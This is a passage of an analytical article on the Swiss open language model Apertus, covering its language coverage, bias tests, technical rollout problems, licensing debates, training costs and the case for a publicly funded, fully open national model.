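Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computer centre, also gave ethical reasons for the choice. He told EPFL that the training data was not copyright-protected and that its owners had released it for AI training. That is an overstatement, because the Apertus team also kept copyrighted web pages whose owners had not objected.

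Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, told Swissinfo that the company often prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's national languages, but that the model is not yet as good as other open-weight models at tasks with several steps. His colleague Federico Magnolfi estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

### Romansh and the 1,800 languages

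Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for the Romansh language, welcomed version 1.5's progress in October 2026. *Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (persoenlich.com, 2026) reports that the organisation pointed to higher human ratings for translations from German into Sursilvan. Those ratings come from the Apertus team's own technical report, so they are not a second test. Lia Rumantscha credits the progress to its work with the University of Zurich, which had developed a Romansh translation system for the organisation. The Apertus team used training material and research from that project, and one of the technical report's authors received support from Lia Rumantscha.

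Lia Rumantscha plans to provide more training material, for example by digitising printed and handwritten documents. It also hopes that recordings from a separate speech project will one day let Apertus speak Romansh, but says many steps remain.

Romansh got far more attention than most of the languages in the training data. In a 2025 fact check, Swissinfo examined the claim that Apertus speaks more than 1,800 languages by trying the model and interviewing its developers and outside experts. The number refers to languages in the pretraining text, and Winkler's test showed that being included there guarantees little. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their examples for instruction following and reasoning concentrate on a few dozen languages, and that they have not evaluated quality in the long tail. The project's website now mentions "1000+ languages", again describing the training.

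### Stereotypes

In December 2025, Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* reported how Apertus responded when prompted to invent people. The model described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich when given someone who "works in engineering, is single and plays video games", and a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez when given a cleaner with three children who loves to cook.

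Swissinfo also compared how Apertus and ChatGPT describe different groups. ChatGPT used emotional words such as "empathetic" for women and for gay and bisexual people, and words such as "rational" for men. Apertus gave similar answers but added that every person is unique. Swissinfo does not say how many times it repeated the prompts, so its examples show that Apertus produces stereotypes but not how often.

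Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, told Swissinfo that the team had filtered the training data to reduce bias, but that version 1.0 did not specifically address gender inclusivity. Version 1.5 does better on BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. The 70B model's score rose from 68.6% to 80.5%, the best result in the team's comparison, and the 8B model's rose from 65.2% to 67.6%. However, the team used BBQ to guide training, so the scores may overstate the improvement in ordinary conversations.

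### Getting the model to run

Many developers had trouble getting Apertus to run. Some parts of its design were unusual, so existing software needed changes before it could load the model. Winkler found that at the first launch, Apertus did not work with llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Apertus needed the latest version of Transformers, a standard software library for language models, or one of a few other programs.

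The problem returned with version 1.5, because the released version of Transformers did not support the new image and audio components. Developers had to install the Swiss team's modified copy of the library. One user therefore removed those components from the 8B model and published the rest as *andreasmartin/apertus-v1.5-8b-text* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This unofficial model works with the standard library and with llama.cpp, but its maker did not fully check that it gives the same answers as the original.

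Xu and colleagues explain that version 1.5 cannot use tools in thinking mode because their training examples never combined the two. If the user forces the model to reason first, it does not call any tools. When reasoning is optional, the model tends to skip it. They add that they did not design the post-training for work that requires a series of tool calls. Liip nevertheless reports in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that its project assistant uses the model to search a project's code history, issue tracker and wiki, and then draft a task for developers.

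A month before the release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried out version 1.5 to look for problems. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, found that after requesting a tool, the 70B model sometimes kept writing and made up the tool's result. The cause was a wrong setting, which the team corrected. In its own manual tests, the team also found that the models sometimes name another company as their maker, especially in less common languages. The released models still do this, although version 1.0 did not. Xu and colleagues suspect that version 1.5 learned this from text generated by other AI models.

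By autumn 2026, Apertus had become much easier to use. People could chat with it on the Public AI website, pay the Swiss company Infomaniak for access to the 70B model, or run the 8B model on a Mac. OnPrem.ai had compressed the 70B model to fit on a single high-end graphics processor. In a single test in September, the team timed replies of the same length at between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds, depending on the provider. It could not compare answer quality, partly because several providers did not offer the kind of access that most of its benchmarks require.

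In September 2026, the Apertus team announced a partnership with Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant Lumo. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the researchers will use feedback that users choose to share to improve Apertus.

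## Is a fully open national model worth its cost?

Anyone can download a stronger open-weight model for free, so the case for spending public money on Apertus depends on what it adds by being fully open and Swiss.

### What openness allows

In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) make the political case for "public AI" as a counterweight to corporations. They want public institutions to train models on properly licensed data, run them on renewable energy and offer them at cost, like a utility. They call Apertus the most advanced public model in the world, and think its policy choices are more innovative than its algorithms.

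The practical case for full openness is mostly about research. Researchers can search the training text and repeat the training, which the weights alone do not allow. They can also use the published checkpoints (copies saved during training) to find out when a fault first appeared. Xu and colleagues point to Apertus Claritas, a public website that collects studies of the models' inner workings, but some of these studies needed only the weights. In one, simple detectors attached to the 8B model's internal state could predict that a reply was about to collapse into repetition, and researchers could try the same with Llama. The tests of the Goldfish method are a better example of how openness helps research, because they depended on knowing which book passages the model had seen and how often.

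Publishing the charter has a similar benefit. An organisation that disagrees with one of its eleven articles can see what to change and retrain the model. The team wrote the charter, then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, whose agreement with the principles averaged 97%. But principles as broad as personal autonomy are easy to agree with. Sanders and Schneier also point out that the scientists have deliberately kept the project independent of politics, so the public has less say over Apertus than over an electricity or water utility.

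AI Singapore, a government programme that makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, is the best-known outside developer to choose Apertus for its openness. It trained the earliest SEA-LION versions from scratch and later adapted open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, whose training data it could not inspect. It has now also built a version on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that Apertus was "one of the few truly open-source models in the world", which matters to researchers who need to know exactly what data went into a model. AI Singapore still adapts other models, so its choice is evidence of demand for transparency, but not evidence that Apertus is the best starting point in general.

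In June 2026, EPFL presented MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building clinical AI models, based partly on Apertus. Open data is clearly useful in medicine. A high score on a medical exam means little if the model has already seen the questions, and only people who can search the training data can check whether it has.

### Is it open source?

The European Open Source AI Index, a website with Dutch research funding, assesses models on 14 criteria covering availability, documentation and access. Its September 2025 entry on Apertus is favourable on ten of them, including the training data, weights and code. The four gaps were a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a package for Ollama (a program for running models on one's own computer) and an unrestricted API. The team has since published both papers, and several companies now offer access to the model.

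One favourable verdict, on licences, is questionable. The criterion is whether the whole project, including all data sources, has licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The entry cites only Apache 2.0, the licence for the weights, which does not cover the ordinary web pages that make up most of the training text.

On the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum, users welcomed the release but objected to the acceptable-use policy, which adds obligations that Apache 2.0 does not contain. People who use Apertus agree to cover ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from that use and to take legal responsibility for any personal data the model processes. The policy advised them to download a filter file every six months to remove details that people have asked the developers to delete.

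One user argued that the policy has a gap, because someone who accepts it can pass the unchanged model on under Apache 2.0, and the next recipient then has to follow only that licence. Another noted that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss also has a usage policy, but a much shorter one in which users agree only to obey the law.

For version 1.5, the team kept both the Apache licence and the policy, and the download page records that each user has accepted the policy. These terms do not stop anyone from inspecting the data or repeating the training, so "fully open" is a fair description. "Open source" is harder to defend in the strict sense, which allows use for any purpose without extra conditions. A company's lawyers would also want to read the promise to cover the universities' legal claims before the company builds a product on Apertus.

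### Does openness make the model weaker?

Two people who build on Apertus think full openness lowers a model's performance. Teo told Swissinfo that truly open developers have to do without some data, which "has consequences on performance and general capabilities". Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, the company behind Ticino's translation tool, described a slight loss of quality compared with companies that use licensed or undisclosed data, but he thinks the gain in digital sovereignty makes up for it.

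Members of the Apertus team measured part of this loss before the launch. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and another on the same collection without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which left 8% fewer tokens. The two models scored about the same on ten general tests, averaging 42.5% with the full collection and 42.8% with the filtered one. For a third model, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had objected, and it averaged 42.6%.

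The effect is small partly because other websites republish the same material. The share of documents with a long verbatim match to the New York Times website fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after filtering. The filtered model also did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead.

Medicine was the clearest exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion filtered tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without pages from nine medical sites that block crawlers, such as WebMD. Adding those pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on health and science claims. Adding the blocked news or mathematics sites made no consistent difference. So developers of medical models, who have good reason to want open data, seem to lose the most from the opt-outs.

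A loss of about two points in one field is far too small to explain why the 70B base model of version 1.0 was 18 points behind Qwen on MMLU, the general knowledge test. But the experiment cannot rule out a larger effect in a 70B model. The small models it used scored only 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so they had little knowledge to lose. Fan and colleagues warn that larger models memorise more, which could make the missing pages matter more. The experiment also covered only the opt-outs, not the Apertus team's other rules, such as the licence requirements for program code and post-training data.

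Other fully open models are a better test of whether openness itself limits performance. On MMLU, K2-V2 matches Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size, and scores well above Apertus 1.5. Publishing the training data therefore doesn't prevent a model from competing with open-weight models of its size. However, this comparison doesn't show how the opt-outs affect performance, because Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that applies them as strictly as the Apertus team.

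Apertus's progress suggests that its data rules were not the main problem. The 8B model gained ten points on MMLU between versions 1.0 and 1.5 under the same rules. More training and better methods evidently closed much of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from giving 40% of the pretraining text to languages other than English, a choice about whom the model should serve that is unrelated to openness.

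### What did it cost?

François Pilet, the journalist who mocked the model's description of Chillon Castle, also attacked the price. Herzog quotes him as saying that the two federal institutes of technology had spent ten million francs on "a modern art performance" while tripling fees for foreign students.

The institutions have published budgets only for the Swiss AI Initiative as a whole. The ETH Board, which oversees the two institutes, gave the initiative 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). According to the launch press release (Swisscom, 2025), this money and computing time fund both Apertus and research into more specialised models. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* also mentions donations and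 money from industry partners. Pilet gives the figure of ten million in francs, but the official statements give it in GPU-hours.

Figures for computing time and energy are more precise:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, GPU-hours | about 6 million | about 2 million |
| Whole project, GPU-hours | perhaps 10 million | 9 million allocated |
| Energy for main training | about 5 GWh | about 1.1 GWh |
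| Energy for whole project | – | about 5 GWh |

Most of these figures come from the two technical reports. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, gave the estimate of 10 million to Sanders and Schneier. The energy figures are also estimates, based on an assumed 560 watts per chip. For version 1.0, Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied that wattage to a run of 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, which allows for interruptions. This comes to nearly 9 million GPU-hours instead of 6 million. Five gigawatt-hours would supply about 1,100 households for a year at 4,500 kilowatt-hours each. CSCS uses hydropower and cools its machines with lake water, so the carbon emissions are low.

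Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing time for version 1.0 was worth $36 million to $100 million at commercial prices of $6 to $10 per GPU-hour. At $3 an hour, it would cost $18 million to $30 million. These figures are what a customer would have paid a cloud provider, not what Switzerland spent, because CSCS already owned Alps. About 20 research staff also worked mainly on the project for six months, and some 80 others contributed part of their time.

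For the Swiss public, the larger loss is the research that other teams could not do in the meantime. Ten million GPU-hours is about a tenth of Alps's annual capacity. At its peak, training version 1.0 used 38% of the machine's GPUs. EPFL reports that the initiative gave out 8.5 million GPU-hours in its third call for large projects, less than the 9 million that went to Apertus 1.5 alone. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community work, acknowledged to Swissinfo that there is debate about how to divide these resources.

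The expense is also recurring. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, who put version 1.0 about two years behind the best American models at its launch, called that gap "enormous in a sector that advances every three months". Closing it, he said, would take new training runs, more computing capacity and more investment. Sanders and Schneier made a harsher comparison. They found the 70B model's benchmark results closest to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT of November 2022, which would make the gap nearly three years. Version 2.0 is due in 2027, according to the official roadmap, and Schlag's team plans to train it at a larger scale on the same supercomputer.

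### Why not run a stronger model?

Antoine Bosselut, another of the project's leaders, defends the cost on grounds of independence. In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* (2026), he said that without such a model of its own, Switzerland would have "no control over the future of AI". He argued that the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight or pass users' data to the US government, and he sees the same risk with Chinese models.

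These are real risks of relying on an online service, but they do not apply to a model that an institution has downloaded. A canton could run Qwen or Gemma in its own data centre and keep its documents there, and neither Alibaba nor Google could switch the model off. The canton would also get better results in most tasks than with Apertus. The main weakness in the sovereignty argument is that control over sensitive data, though a good reason to avoid ChatGPT, does not require building Apertus.

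For comparison, *Apertus and the Messy Case for AI Sovereignty* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes a local initiative in the Dutch city of Groningen that aims to reduce dependence on American and Chinese AI by adapting a Qwen model. Technically knowledgeable users of X mocked it because such adaptation is routine. Hoeijmakers sees their point but thinks the project raises a serious question about what Europeans need to be able to do themselves.

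A country that only adapts foreign models depends on companies continuing to release them. If Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen, users could keep the versions they had, but those would slowly fall behind. Having built Apertus, Switzerland would still have the people, code and data to train another large model from scratch. Xu and colleagues list this expertise, and the ability to teach it to the next generation of engineers, among the project's purposes. It is a form of insurance whose benefit is hard to quantify. The benefit is limited for now, because a saved copy of Qwen3.5 would remain stronger than Apertus until the Swiss team caught up.

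The independence is also incomplete. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and the team used Alibaba's Qwen models during post-training, including one that scored how well version 1.0's answers followed the Swiss charter. Amazon's cloud business has donated some of the computing power for free public access to Apertus. Ibrahim (2025) noted in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* that for many people, true AI sovereignty remains out of reach despite the millions Switzerland has invested.

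Apertus still has the advantage of transparency over Qwen, since nobody outside Alibaba can check what data Qwen's models were trained on. But transparency alone does not justify a Swiss model, because K2 and OLMo are also fully open, and Swiss taxpayers did not pay for them. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), calls Apertus the world's first fully open large language model, but Apertus's own developers, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, name several earlier ones.

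Apertus's advantages over those models are more specific. Its developers respect opt-outs retroactively, it handles Romansh far better than its rivals, and the 8B model leads fully open models of its size on multilingual tests. Public institutions also decide its future, whereas the Allen Institute, which makes OLMo, is a private non-profit that gets its computing power from Google and Nvidia. An administration that needs a Romansh translator or documented training data can benefit from Apertus today, but one that wants the most accurate answers from a model on its own servers has little reason to choose it.

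### Who uses it?

Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2026, according to Swissinfo. A report carried by Swissinfo at the end of October put the total above six million and said Apertus had overtaken its French rival Mistral, but did not specify which Mistral models or what period it compared.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. They include developers who try the model once and delete it, and repeat downloads by servers that fetch a new copy each time they start. But a single download can serve a whole cantonal administration, and the counts leave out people who use Apertus through another company's app.

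Lavrovsky told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions. However, a deployment can be anything from a trial to a service that people use every day, and some derived versions only compress the model or remove parts of it. One user is a school in Nigeria that, according to Herzog, can now develop lessons in a language largely missing from other models. Lavrovsky acknowledged that it is still unclear how far the model's potential is turning into actual use and tangible value.

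The partnership with Proton could provide a better answer. Users of Proton's assistant Lumo can now select Apertus 1.5 and send the researchers feedback. Schlag told Netzwoche that feedback from real use was the one thing open models had lacked. Lumo also offers other models, so the share of users who choose Apertus and keep using it would be a better measure of demand than the number of downloads.
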